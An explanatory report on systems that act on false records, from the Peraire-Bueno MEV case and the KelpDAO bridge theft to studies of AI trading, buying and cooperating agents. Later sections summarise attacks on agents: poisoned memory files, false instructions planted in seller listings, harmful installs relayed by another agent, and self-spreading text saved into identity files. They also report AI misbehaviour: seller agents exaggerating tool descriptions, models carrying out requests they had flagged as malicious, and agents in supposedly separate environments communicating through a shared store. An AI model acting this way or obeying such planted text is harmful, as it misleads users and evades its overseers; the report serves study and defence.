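On the Ethereum blockchain, transactions wait in a queue until a computer called a validator adds a batch of them, called a block, to the chain. Many are public while they wait, and trading bots read them and try to profit by placing their own trades just before and after them. A bot's profit depends on the order of transactions within the block, so its operator needs some assurance that nobody will rearrange them. Much of that assurance comes from software called MEV-Boost, which hides a proposed block's contents from the validator until the validator has signed a commitment to it.

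US prosecutors accused two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, of exploiting this arrangement to take about $25 million from the bots in about twelve seconds. According to Steptoe's *From MIT to Federal Trial*, the charges of wire fraud and conspiracy centred on secretly inserting and reordering transactions within a block. Prosecutors alleged two deceptions: that the brothers attracted the bots with bait transactions and then replaced a purchase with a sale, and that they used an invalid signature to make MEV-Boost reveal the block too early. The defence answered that the bait transactions contained no promise about their order in the block, and also cited Eisenberg's acquittal.

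The bots' orders made sense only in the block that their operators expected, but the bots did not check that the published block would be the same, and nothing guaranteed it. Examining the pending transactions more closely would not have revealed the problem, because the change came afterwards. The safeguard had to be in MEV-Boost, on which the bots relied.

The brothers' first trial ended in 2025 without a verdict. In 2026 the judge acquitted them both, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*. This acquittal is probably more final than Eisenberg's, because US rules against trying a person twice let prosecutors appeal when a judge sets aside a guilty verdict, but generally not when a judge acquits after a jury fails to agree.

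### The liquidations of 10 and 11 October 2025

In October 2025 a great many automatic liquidations happened at once, and there is no good evidence that anyone manipulated the prices behind them. Cryptocurrencies fell sharply on the evening of 10 October, after a US threat of new tariffs on China. Over that day and the next, exchanges and lending programs forcibly closed more than $19 billion of positions that traders had opened with borrowed money, by the count of CoinGecko, a data company. It puts $3.21 billion of this in the single minute of 21:15 UTC. (CoinGecko also attributes about 70% of the total to a 40-minute period, but the $6.93 billion that it gives for that period is closer to 36%.)

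The dispute is about Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Its customers could use several kinds of token as collateral, including USDe, which Ethena issues and designed to stay at one dollar. The Defiant's *The Ultimate 10/10 Crash Autopsy* reports that USDe fell to $0.65 on Binance while trading at $0.99 on two other platforms. Binance valued the collateral using prices from its own order book, which had become thin. For the hypothetical loan of $700 against 1,000 tokens, the health factor is 1.13 at a price of $0.99, but at $0.65 it falls to 0.74, which triggers liquidation.

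Binance's critics blame this choice of price. In The Defiant's *Is Binance to Blame?*, the investor Haseeb Qureshi calls Binance's oracle poorly implemented. A representative of Ethena argued in Brave New Coin's *USDe Depeg on Binance* that lenders who took prices from the largest markets would have liquidated nobody. Ethena had an obvious interest in this explanation, but the prices on other platforms support it. The head of OKX, a rival exchange, blamed a Binance promotion that paid 12% on USDe, arguing that it encouraged customers to borrow against USDe to buy more of it, which turned a market shock into a wider breakdown. Binance rejected that account.

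Binance's defence relies on the order of events. According to its records, quoted in The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025), the market reached its low between 21:20 and 21:21, while the severe fall in USDe and two similar tokens came after 21:36. In its *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures*, Binance adds that its main trading systems worked normally, though some modules failed briefly after 21:18.

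If those times are right, the mispriced collateral did not cause the crash. They don't rule out the narrower charge that Binance liquidated customers between 21:36 and 22:16 whose collateral was still good, and Binance's later payments suggest that it did. It paid affected users about $283 million to cover the difference between their liquidation price and the market price at midnight (The Block, 2025). Two days later it announced another $300 million for forcibly liquidated customers (Bloomberg, *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated in Selloff*, 2025).

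Binance's program also didn't check whether the price it used reflected what USDe was worth. The $0.65 was an authentic and current price for a small amount of USDe on one exchange, but the program used it to value everyone's USDe. Using the exchange's own order book had some justification, since that is where an exchange would have to sell the collateral in a hurry. Binance has since added each token's redemption price, which is what the issuer pays for returned tokens, to its calculation and set a soft minimum price for USDe. If USDe ever really loses its value, a price that cannot fall far enough will let people borrow against bad collateral, much as they could at Mango.

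### KelpDAO and Aave, April 2026

The largest well-documented case of 2026 involved a false message about what had happened on another blockchain. Kelp (also known as KelpDAO) issues a token called rsETH against deposits of ether, Ethereum's currency. A bridge lets copies of rsETH circulate on other chains. A contract on Ethereum locks the originals and releases them when someone destroys the same number of copies elsewhere. The contract cannot check the other chains directly, just as the pump company's payment program could not check the loading dock. It relied on one verifier, a service run by LayerZero Labs, to read the other chain and sign a statement about it.

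On 18 April 2026 the contract received a signed but false message that 116,500 rsETH had been destroyed on a chain called Unichain, and it released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million, to the attacker. According to Aave's *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026), Unichain's counter of outgoing messages was at 307 when Ethereum accepted message number 308. The same verifier approved a second false message, for 40,000 rsETH, but by then Kelp had frozen the receiving address.

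According to LayerZero's incident report, the attackers tampered with two of the company's internal servers that supplied the verifier with blockchain data. They never took the verifier's signing key. The servers sent false data to the verifier and correct data to LayerZero's monitoring tools. The verifier also used an outside source, but the attackers overloaded it, and the verifier continued with data from only the two compromised servers. Stopping the verifier during the outage would have prevented the theft but would have delayed honest transfers. Security firms that investigated attribute the attack to a North Korean group.

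The verifier failed to check the integrity of the chain data and accepted altered data. The bridge contract correctly identified the message's signer and confirmed that the signer was allowed to decide, but it had no other way to check whether the message was true.

LayerZero and Kelp disputed who was to blame for there being only one verifier. LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026), published a day after the attack, blamed Kelp for ignoring advice to use several and said the protocol had "functioned exactly as intended". Kelp replied that the single verifier was LayerZero's documented default and that LayerZero had approved it, according to yyctrader's *Kelp DAO Accuses LayerZero of Deflecting Blame for $300M Bridge Hack*. About three weeks after the attack, LayerZero apologised and admitted fault over the single-verifier setup, according to The Block's *LayerZero issues public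 apology for Kelp DAO exploit response*. Its full report still says that Kelp had gone from two verifiers to one, as The Defiant relates, which can be true even if Kelp's account is too. LayerZero's verifier no longer signs where it would be the only one.

The attacker could borrow against the stolen tokens without selling them, and within minutes began sending some to the lending program Aave as collateral. Aave's contracts accepted 89,567 rsETH at a value of about $221 million and lent out about $193 million against them. Its operators began freezing the asset at around 19:00 UTC, nearly an hour and a half after the theft. Aave reported that its contracts, oracles and liquidations all worked as designed, and that appears to be correct.

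The missing check here was whether the price was current. The attacker's rsETH was genuine, but its price dated from before the theft. About 112,000 rsETH had lost their backing, and nobody had yet decided which holders would bear the loss. Aave's report estimated that Aave could lose $123.7 million if Kelp spread the shortfall over all holders, and $230.1 million if it fell only on holders outside Ethereum. The first figure is lower because each loan has some spare collateral, and spreading the loss over more loans lets more of that collateral absorb it.

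Two days after the theft, Aave warned in its report that the oracle might keep supplying the old rate for some time. An earlier sign had appeared on Ethereum, where Aave's largest market runs, when the bridge contract's balance dropped from 116,723 rsETH to 223 in a single block.

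## How do AI trading and buying agents act on false records?

The lending programs at Mango and Aave applied fixed rules to whatever price they received. An agent built on a language model could in principle do better, because it can compare a strange balance or surprising headline with everything else it has read and wait before acting. Researchers have tested whether agents do this by giving them false records of their holdings and false news, and by letting sellers exaggerate to buying agents.

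### TradeTrap: a month of replayed trading

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) tested two trading agents by replaying recorded US market prices from 1 to 31 October for about 100 stocks in the Nasdaq-100. Each agent started with $5,000 and no shares. In the adaptive agent, the model chose which tools to use and when to trade. The other agent had a fixed pipeline of analysis, decision and order. Each experiment disturbed only one component, so any change in the result should come from that component.

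Two of the experiments concern the agent's record of its own holdings. In the first, the agents looked up their holdings in a file kept between sessions. The researchers periodically added false entries showing that the agent had sold its shares and bought different ones. The agents treated these entries as their own history and planned their next trades around them. The adaptive agent's return for the month fell from 7.81% to 1.88%, or from about $390 to $94. The fixed-pipeline agent went from a gain of 0.99% to a loss of 0.17%, a difference of about $58.

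The agents missed some of the market's gains and bought at bad moments, but neither account collapsed, and the adaptive agent's returns even became less volatile. Someone watching only the value of either account might have thought the agent had had a mediocre month. The agents never established who had written the entries or whether the exchange had matching trades.

In the second experiment the record of trades stayed correct, and the researchers changed only the answer that an agent received when it asked how many shares it held. For the chosen stock, the adaptive agent always received the answer zero. The fixed-pipeline agent always received the same positive number. The results for the month were far apart:

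| | Adaptive, true answer | Adaptive, always zero | Fixed pipeline, true answer | Fixed pipeline, always the same holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total return | 7.81% | 9.83% | 0.91% | −61.02% |
| Average share of capital in the market | 74.58% | 87.62% | 20.78% | 646.86% |
| Average size of the largest position | 26.07% | 43.96% | 12.72% | 97.59% |
| Largest fall from a peak | 2.33% | 3.12% | 1.59% | 91.97% |

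### A ledger that always shows zero

A small made-up account shows why an agent in this position keeps buying. The agent has $1,000 and wants to own two shares of one company. Each morning it asks how many it holds and buys whatever is missing. The true answer on the first day is zero, so it buys two shares at $100 and has $800 left. On the second day the account holds two shares, but the answer is zero again, and the agent buys two more. Its reasoning is sound at every step, given what it reads. If the price rises by $5 a day, the account develops like this:

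| Day | Price | Holding the agent reads | Shares bought | Shares actually held | Cash left | True value of the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | 0 | 2 | 2 | $800 | $1,000 |
| 2 | $105 | 0 | 2 | 4 | $590 | $1,010 |
| 3 | $110 | 0 | 2 | 6 | $370 | $1,030 |
| 4 | $115 | 0 | 2 | 8 | $140 | $1,060 |
| 5 | $120 | 0 | 0 (too little cash) | 8 | $140 | $1,100 |

With true answers, the agent would have bought two shares on the first day and stopped, and the account would have ended at $1,040. The false answer raised the gain from 4% to 10%. If the price had instead fallen by $5 a day, the agent could have afforded two shares on all five days. With the same false answer, it would have ended with ten shares worth $80 each and $100 in cash, a loss of 10% instead of the 4% it would have lost with true answers.

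The fixed-pipeline agent in TradeTrap had the opposite problem. Suppose an agent owns five shares, wants three, and always reads five. It sells two a day, and on the third day it sells a share that it doesn't have. Brokers allow this, under the name of short selling: the seller borrows the share and must buy one back later, at whatever it then costs. The agent in the experiment kept selling in this way while the market rose. It built up positions worth more than six times its capital, and its $5,000 shrank to $1,928.82. (That is a loss of 61.4%, slightly more than the 61.02% in the table. The difference doesn't matter much here.)

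Both agents could have detected the problem without any outside information by comparing their reported cash with their reported holdings. In the made-up account, $860 has left the cash balance by the fourth day, yet the holding is still zero. Those two numbers cannot both be right unless somebody has taken the shares. Similarly, the fixed-pipeline agent's reported cash kept growing with each sale while its reported holding never shrank.

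An agent can also lose track of its holdings without anyone altering the record. In another TradeTrap run, a false price feed showed Microsoft and Apple falling by about 60% and recovering the next day. The adaptive agent bought when the prices fell and sold everything when they recovered. A day later it decided not to trade, reasoning that it still held the nine Apple shares it had sold the day before.

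### Why the higher return counts as a failure

The adaptive agent made more money with a false record than with a true one, but it did so by taking a larger risk that happened to be profitable in October. Its plan was to spread its money, yet its largest position averaged 44% of the account, up from 26%, and at one point reached 63%. Yan and colleagues describe this as a conversion into a buy-and-hold strategy for a single stock, which exaggerates a little, though the agent's holdings did become more concentrated. The agent's records understated the risk to the account's owner.

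The usual adjustments for risk don't fix this. The Calmar ratio, which divides the yearly return by the largest fall from a peak, improved from 64.36 to 68.19 when the agent read false holdings. The Sharpe ratio, which compares the average return with how much returns vary, was 1.98 for the fixed-pipeline agent that lost 61%, high enough to look respectable. Presumably a few very large daily gains kept the average positive while the account shrank. Profit measures the combined effect of the record, the agent's decisions and the market, and in a single month the market can easily outweigh the other two.

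A test of integrity would compare the agent's record with one that the agent cannot change. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a fictional example in which an agent's record shows 3,000 shares of Nvidia and the broker's statement shows 2,800. The discrepancy is visible on any day, whether or not the trade is making money. Firms already reconcile their books daily, but an agent also keeps beliefs and positions in its own memory, where an error can affect later orders without triggering any risk control. Ren and colleagues surveyed research on trading agents and found that books and records were among the least studied areas. The US guidance on model risk that took effect in April 2026 excludes AI agents.

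The exact TradeTrap figures are less certain than the mechanism. They cover a single month in which the market rose, and they leave out fees and the difference between the expected price and the price an order gets. Those costs would have fallen most heavily on an agent that kept buying. TradeTrap reports one result for each condition, with no repeated runs to show how much the results vary by chance. The undisturbed fixed-pipeline agent returned 0.91% in one table and 0.99% in another, with volatility of 9.29% and 5.70% respectively, which suggests two separate runs that traded quite differently. A loss of 61% is far outside that sort of variation, but the adaptive agent's extra two percentage points may be within it.

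The false-news experiment also has no genuine-news baseline for the fixed-pipeline agent, so we can't tell whether the false stories helped it, hurt it or made no difference. The adaptive agent returned 11.59% with genuine news and 5.26% with fabricated news. The fixed-pipeline agent returned 5.83% with fabricated news. Yan and colleagues call this close to its undisturbed result, but their other tables list the undisturbed result as below 1%.

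### What published trading agents check

TradeTrap covers two of the many designs that builders can copy. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) rated 15 academic designs on nine points. Four concern sudden market falls, for example whether an agent can stop trading without waiting for the language model. The other five concern security, including how the agent treats its news sources, how it protects its memory, and whether the system could limit the damage from a hijacked agent. They gave each design full, partial or no credit on each point, based on what its paper described.

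No design received full credit for its handling of sources, because none of the papers describes both a record of where each item came from and confirmation from a second source. Eight designs received partial credit, usually because several agents debate or vote on the information, and seven received none. A debate can filter out noise, but if all the participants have read the same false story, it may only make the story sound better supported. On the four points about market falls, 39 of the 60 ratings were "no credit" and none was full. On security, nine of the 75 ratings were full, all for designs that lacked the feature an attacker would use, such as a long-term memory that could be corrupted.

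Seven of the designs have released code, and Wang and Saxena had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, examine it in three separate runs. None of the seven enforces a limit on losses or position size outside the language model. Four save memory to disk and later reuse it without checking what was written, the weakness the TradeTrap researchers exploited with invented trades. QuantAgent's released code lacks the risk agent and the automatic loss limit that its paper describes.

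No release contains code for placing orders, so these research prototypes can't lose anyone's money until somebody connects them to a broker. The individual ratings are less reliable than the findings about the code, such as the missing loss limits. A control that a paper doesn't mention may still exist, and a parallel assessment by a language model disagreed with the human raters on 53% of the judgments.

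### One false headline and hundreds of agents

TradeTrap used recorded prices, so a misled agent's orders could not move them, whereas in a live market they would. Wang and Saxena found no study that measures how much a compromised agent moves a market where other language-model agents trade. The question has some practical importance because six of their 15 designs received no credit for keeping such an agent contained. By September 2026, Robinhood, a US brokerage, had reported more than 150,000 accounts for trading by AI agents.

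Their own simulation covers a related case, in which one false headline reaches nearly all the agents and none of them has been taken over. They first tested three 2026 models. Each model held 300 shares and saw recent prices, sometimes with an unsourced headline reporting that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was investigating the company's accounts. GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of the cases with the headline, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in all of them. When they sold, they nearly always sold all their shares.

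The researchers also tested the models on real hoaxes. All three sold every time on the fake press release that briefly wiped $2.2 billion off Emulex's market value in 2000. On the false Associated Press tweet of 2013, with "Barack Obama" changed to "the President", DeepSeek sold in 99% of decisions and Gemini in 96%. Luna almost always held its shares, both here and on a fake report of an explosion at the Pentagon, and usually replied that the item needed confirmation. So at least one model can hold off on unconfirmed news, which the trading programs of 2013 didn't do, but not reliably, since it sold on the Emulex release. When the tweet kept the president's name, Gemini sold in only 28% of decisions, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the item a hoax. It seems to have recognised that particular tweet, which wouldn't help it with a new hoax.

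Wang and Saxena then simulated a market for a single stock. Each agent made a decision once every four minutes, using the probabilities measured for its model, and other traders bought whenever the price fell below the stock's true value. They counted a fall of at least 5% as a flash crash. The false headline caused a crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents and in 92% with 200. With 300 or more agents, it caused a crash in every run, whichever model they used. The agents sold whole positions within a few minutes of one another, faster than the other traders could buy.

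Some of the agents also reacted to falling prices when there was no false record. When a large outside seller pushed the price down by 9.2%, 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the fall to 17.3%, because the model tends to sell after a sharp drop if its position is already losing money. Luna agents made no difference, since Luna did not trade on price changes alone. A compromised agent could presumably start the same process by selling, but nobody has measured how many shares it would need to sell.

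The simulated stock was thinly traded, and in a market five times as deep, it took 1,500 agents to make a crash nearly certain. When 400 agents each had their own decision cycle of one to ten minutes, the headline caused a crash in only 13% of runs, but with 600 agents it still caused one in 97%. Real agents don't share a clock, so the smaller thresholds are probably too low for most real markets.

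### Buying agents and fake reviews

A buying agent has to rely heavily on what sellers write about themselves, and a fake award in a seller's own description can pass every check on integrity, provenance and authority.

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which agents ordered meals or hired contractors for imaginary customers. Each customer wanted particular items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. The buying agent searched a list of businesses, exchanged messages with the sellers' agents, received offers and paid. The researchers then let some businesses put false material in their descriptions: invented awards and certificates, invented reviews, warnings about competitors, or text disguised as instructions to the buying agent.

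Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no response to any of these tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were mostly unaffected, though Gemini had some trouble with the more forceful of the two kinds of false instruction. GPT-4o (from 2024) and the small open models GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B did much worse. False instructions often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business, and fake awards and reviews also brought it more money, especially from the two open models. Another open model, Qwen3-14B, completed too few purchases for its results to mean much.

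Even the good results show only that a model disregarded the claims. Agents in this market could search, send and receive messages, and pay, but they had no way to ask the awarding body whether an award was real. The experiment therefore couldn't test whether they would have checked.

Most of the models also compared offers very little. In a separate test of the order in which offers arrived, the models accepted the first one between 60% and 100% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was hard to fool with fake awards, took the first offer every time in some conditions. A seller may therefore be able to win sales by replying quickly, without faking reviews. The market was static, and agents could not learn from a bad purchase.

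### Exaggerated tool descriptions and 2026 models

Newer models do not always do better. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as buyers in a market for data tools, software that agents call to look up facts such as a product's price or an account's follower count. The researchers took ten real tools for Amazon and ten for Instagram from an online store. They ran all of them beforehand to learn which ones could answer each of 360 questions per platform. A buyer saw one question and short descriptions of ten tools, then chose among them.

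Each tool had a seller agent that could rewrite the tool's description after every round. The agent was instructed only to get its tool selected more often, with no mention of exaggeration or honesty. It could see a real sample of the tool's output, so it had enough information to describe the tool accurately.

With all five seller models, the descriptions came to claim more than the tools delivered. With four of the models, buyers hardly suffered, and some did slightly better because longer feature lists helped them identify the good tools. With the fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, about half of the claims had no support in the sample the seller had seen. The sellers also copied whichever descriptions were winning until the texts were nearly the same. Buyers' success on Amazon questions fell from 88–89% to 29–31%, close to the 28% expected from random choice. On Instagram questions it fell from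 74–80% to 40%.

By then the buyers were choosing the first tool in the list for 61% to 79% of the questions. The descriptions no longer contained the information they needed, and the experiment hid vendor names, usage counts and any record of past failures, which a real buyer might have. All ten sellers in a market also used the same model, which would rarely happen in a real store. The result is therefore close to a worst case for buyers, but it shows that a capable model cannot recover a fact once all ten descriptions leave it out.

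In a shorter rerun on Amazon, Tang and colleagues added one sentence to the Gemini sellers' instructions, asking them to claim only what their tools return, and the exaggeration became mild. Buyers can't count on vendors to include that sentence, because vendors write the instructions and gain from leaving it out. The store observes the tools running, so it could publish what each one returned next to what its seller claims.

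## Do AI agents check where shared information came from?

The buying agents in Toolflation had little to read except the sellers' own descriptions. Most agents read a mixture of sources, such as the user's request, database results, saved notes, and messages from other agents. The model receives all of these as text, and often little more than a label or a position in that text distinguishes records that should determine a decision from those that shouldn't.

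Tests of how well models distinguish between sources seem to contradict one another. Models change their answers when a statement is labelled as coming from an untrusted source. Yet in a 2025 test every model carried out a harmful request that another agent had passed on, and in 2026 agents used numbers from a data store without knowing who had put them there. Part of the confusion is that "checking the source" can mean three things. A model notices a source if its behaviour depends on who made the statement. It discounts the source if it gives less weight to a writer who lacks authority. It is unaffected if it acts as it would have acted without the statement. A model that heavily discounts a statement can still make a mistake because of it, and a model may be unaffected only because it never read the statement.

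### Changing only the label

*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to email a contract to Alice. Its prompt contains Alice's address from a trusted directory, an old address from memory, and an outside note that names somebody else. The agent may pick the right address even though the note made the wrong one more likely. An ordinary test would count this as a success without detecting the note's influence.

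Authority also depends on the decision. The old address doesn't compete with the choice to send an email, but it does compete for the recipient field. The researchers therefore examined the choice of tool and two of the tool's settings separately in each of 450 tasks, which gave 1,350 decisions. For each decision they did the following:

1. They gave the model the evidence it needed, some neutral material, and a rule stating which sources may settle a decision.
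2. They added one statement, which either supported the right answer or named a competing one.
3. They ran the same prompt twice, with the statement in the same words and the same place, labelled once as trusted and current and once as untrusted and external.

Any difference between the two runs should therefore come from the label. Across five models, the runs led to different actions in 5.4% of the competing cases and 1.7% of the supporting ones. In the competing cases, changing the label from trusted to untrusted corrected a wrong answer 4.0% of the time and made a right one wrong 1.2% of the time. So the source label did affect the models' actions, mostly for the better.

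Most statements don't change the action at all, so Liao and colleagues also measured how strongly a model favoured the right answer. A language model assigns a probability *p* to each token, which is a word or part of a word. The measure adds up the log-odds of the answer's tokens:

support = sum over the tokens of ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

A competing statement lowered support by 2.079 on average when it was labeled "trusted" and by 1.098 when it was labeled "untrusted", so the "untrusted" label removed only about half of the effect. These numbers are close to the natural logarithms of 8 and 3, which means that for a one-token answer, a trusted statement divides the odds by about eight and an untrusted one by about three. If the model began with a 95% probability for the right answer (odds of 19 to 1), the trusted statement would reduce it to 70% and the untrusted one to 86%.

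Unlike competing statements, supporting statements had practically no effect when labeled untrusted, but they raised support for the answer by 0.448 when labeled trusted. It would be odd if models could ignore untrusted statements that support an answer but not those that compete with it. However, the comparison is only rough, because the two kinds of statement had different contents and an answer that is already well supported has little room to gain.

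The error rates are the most direct evidence of whether the added statements affected the models. The models chose wrongly in 6.7% of decisions before the researchers added anything, and in 9.5% after they added a competing statement marked untrusted. When the statement was marked trusted, the error rate was 12.2%, but this result is harder to interpret. The prompt allowed trusted, current records to settle decisions, so following such a record was partly justified.

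Removing the rule raised errors with an untrusted competing statement from 9.5% to 14.9%. The benefit varied widely between models. With the rule, Mistral Small's errors fell from 20.8% to 2.7%, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite's did not fall. The rule seems to have made models more accurate in general rather than better at telling sources apart. It also reduced errors when the competing statement carried the trusted label, and the label changed actions about as often with the rule as without it.

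A correct action can also depend on good evidence staying available. In one task, a passenger had authorized two bags, but an old preference in the prompt said four. Qwen3-4B correctly chose two. When the researchers deleted the authorization, it chose four, and when they also deleted the old preference, it chose two again. This pattern appeared in 2.4% of comparisons. An agent like this would pass a test in which every lookup works but act wrongly when a lookup fails. The exact rate depends on which statements count as unauthorized, and outside annotators agreed with the researchers' labels only 79% of the time.

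These percentages don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately filled the tasks with conflicting evidence. The models were released in 2024 and 2025, and all have openly available weights. The measure of support needs the probability of every token in the answer, which closed services don't fully provide. The label was a line of text that was always accurate. In a real system, an agent learns a record's source from the tool that returned it or the file that held it, and someone who can forge a record can probably also label it "trusted".

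### Requests from another agent

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested whether agents would install a harmful program on the computer they ran on. The request came in the user's prompt, in a document the agent looked up, or from another agent. Of 18 models, 17 complied with the user's prompt, 15 with the document and all 18 with the other agent. Llama 4 resisted both the prompt and the document, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 resisted only the document.

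Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy. Their result, that 18 of 18 models were vulnerable, is alarming, but it is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it appears. They counted a model as vulnerable if it complied once in up to 18 attempts, so the totals don't show how often any model complied. And because 17 of the 18 models had already failed the direct test, the test with another agent could add at most one more.

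The set-up also matters, because the receiving agent's only job was to carry out the first agent's instructions, and its own instructions contained little about security. The first agent read the harmful request in a document that an outsider had altered, then passed it on. The receiving agent saw an instruction from its usual partner and had no record of the document behind it. This is Hardy's confused deputy problem with one more step. Even perfect knowledge of the sender's identity would not have helped, because the sender was genuine.

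Noticing the danger did not always help either. In the direct test, five models identified the request as malicious and carried it out anyway.

These models date from 2024 and 2025. Two studies from 2026 show how newer models treat other agents, though neither repeats this test. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measured how much models will pay to check a teammate's work. In Chen's game, four agents need a four-part password to escape. Each agent knows one part. For the other parts, it can see which teammates have endorsed an answer, but not the answer itself. It can spend a coin to work out another part. The game eliminates any agent that submits a wrong password, and if nobody submits a password, it eliminates an agent at random. Three of the agents were copies of the model under test, and the fourth was a script whose reliability Chen controlled.

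When the scripted teammate was always right, four models learned to check much less than versions of themselves with no memory of earlier games. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 4.9 checks per game to 1.3, and GPT-5.1 went from 2.8 to 0.4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also cut their checks by more than half. GPT-5.4 mini reduced its checks only a little, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. So these models can check when the game offers it as a move, and most of them adjust how often they check based on the teammate's record.

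Sensible people behave this way too, but a good record is evidence about the teammate, not about its latest message. Anyone who took over a reliable teammate would presumably benefit from its reputation until something went wrong. In one version of the game, the teammate was right for three games and then wrong twice. Opus's checks rose to 2.5 per game and Sonnet's rose from 2.2 to 2.9. These extra checks came after the failures, when the pump company would already have lost its money. After a single early failure, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro concentrated their checks on the teammate that had erred, while the two Claude models checked everyone.

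Constant checking did not solve the problem in this game. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which never stopped checking its teammates, had the lowest score in every scenario with a failing teammate, and 99% of its eliminations happened because nobody submitted a password. The ranking would change with different costs, and the figures for the reliable teammate come from only five runs per model.

### When a message becomes an instruction

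A message can also lose its source when an agent saves it. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied text that includes a request to store it and pass it on. In one set-up, two agents exchange messages in a short session. The software then erases the conversation, and each agent keeps only its files. One of these is an identity file, which the software loads into the agent's standing instructions at the start of every session. The agent has to open any other workspace file itself and decide what to do with it.

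An agent that had saved the text then met a new agent. The outcome depended heavily on where the carrier had saved it:

| Where the carrier kept the text | Share of carriers | Text took hold in the next agent | Carrier did not pass it on | Next agent did not take it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity file | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Ordinary workspace file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Most of the gap between identity files and ordinary files comes from whether the carrier passed the text on. When it did, the text took hold about 71% of the time from identity files and 55% from ordinary ones. A stranger had written the text in both cases. Carriers often overlooked or dismissed it in an ordinary file, but they usually acted on the same kind of text in an identity file, where an agent's owner normally puts instructions.

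The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because the agents chose where to save the text. Those that put it in an ordinary file may have recorded it with less conviction, which could have influenced the next session. But Papadopoulos and colleagues have good reason to regard an identity file that an agent can rewrite as a serious weakness, because it lets an outside message become one of the agent's own instructions.

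Some 2026 models resisted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass the text on even when the researchers had put it in the model's own identity file, and it warned the other agent instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, though less so when its identity file was empty. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so a more capable model is not necessarily a more careful one. (Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two were in its fellows programme.)

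Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's standing instructions stopped nearly all of the spread. The warning still worked after the researchers tried to develop texts that would get past it, and in many cases the warned agent persuaded the agent carrying the idea to clean up its own file. Telling agents they were on a social network also made them considerably more suspicious. The models could evidently discount a stranger's message, but many didn't until something in the prompt suggested it.

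Agents with a coding task also spread the text less, but mostly because the ones carrying it got distracted by their project files and forgot about it. Someone who measured only the spread might mistake this for caution.

The 55% rate is for texts that the researchers had selected, over repeated rounds, for how well they spread. The same procedure failed to produce a text that spread through messages alone on a copy of Moltbook, a social network for agents. The researchers found several attempts on the real Moltbook, but none was very successful.

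### A store with no names on the entries

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in supposedly separate test environments exchanged messages through a shared package store. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) say this incident prompted their much smaller experiment, in which nobody told the agents that other agents existed.

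Each run had four agents with short arithmetic tasks, two of which were halves of one problem. In one run, an agent had to multiply the digit sum of 861298 by a second digit sum, but only another agent had the number for that second sum. Neither agent alone could reach the correct answer, 34 × 39 = 1,326. The prompt described a store for intermediate results as part of each agent's own workspace, but all four agents shared the same store. It showed each entry's name and value but not its author, though an agent could check its own steps to see that it had not written an entry.

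These are the results from the original version of the experiment, counting only valid runs:

| Model | At least one of the pair saved something | Some agent read another's entry | Both of the pair got the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| GPT-5 nano | 49 of 49 | 45 of 49 | 15 of 49 |
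| GPT-5.4 mini | 34 of 49 | 26 of 49 | 12 of 49 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30 of 96 | 6 of 96 | 1 of 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The models at the bottom have low numbers because they rarely saved anything, which left their partners nothing to find, so those numbers are not evidence of caution about unknown sources. Across both versions of the experiment, an agent saw another agent's entry listed in 501 valid runs, and an agent read such an entry in 493 of them. The researchers also put the missing numbers into the store beforehand, with no author. Both agents then got the right answer in 48 of 50 runs with Claude Sonnet 5 and in all 50 with Gemini 3.7 Flash.

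Using those numbers was reasonable, because the prompt called the store the agent's own, the entry had the name that the task used, and the agent had no other way to finish. The pump company's payment program does the same thing when it reads "delivered". One GPT-6 Astra agent did reject an entry. It found 77 under the name where it had saved its own answer, 52, concluded that the stored value was wrong and submitted 52. It could check the value without knowing its source because it could work out the answer itself. Similarly, a buying agent in Magentic Marketplace could have ignored a fake award without learning who invented it.

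Abrahamsson and colleagues call the agents' behaviour coordination, a word that may suggest the agents meant to cooperate. The experiment does show that the entries influenced the result. When the researchers gave each agent a private store that looked identical, the number of runs in which both GPT-6 Astra agents succeeded fell from 49 of 50 to none. In a second version, which another researcher built from a written protocol, the number fell from 47 to none.

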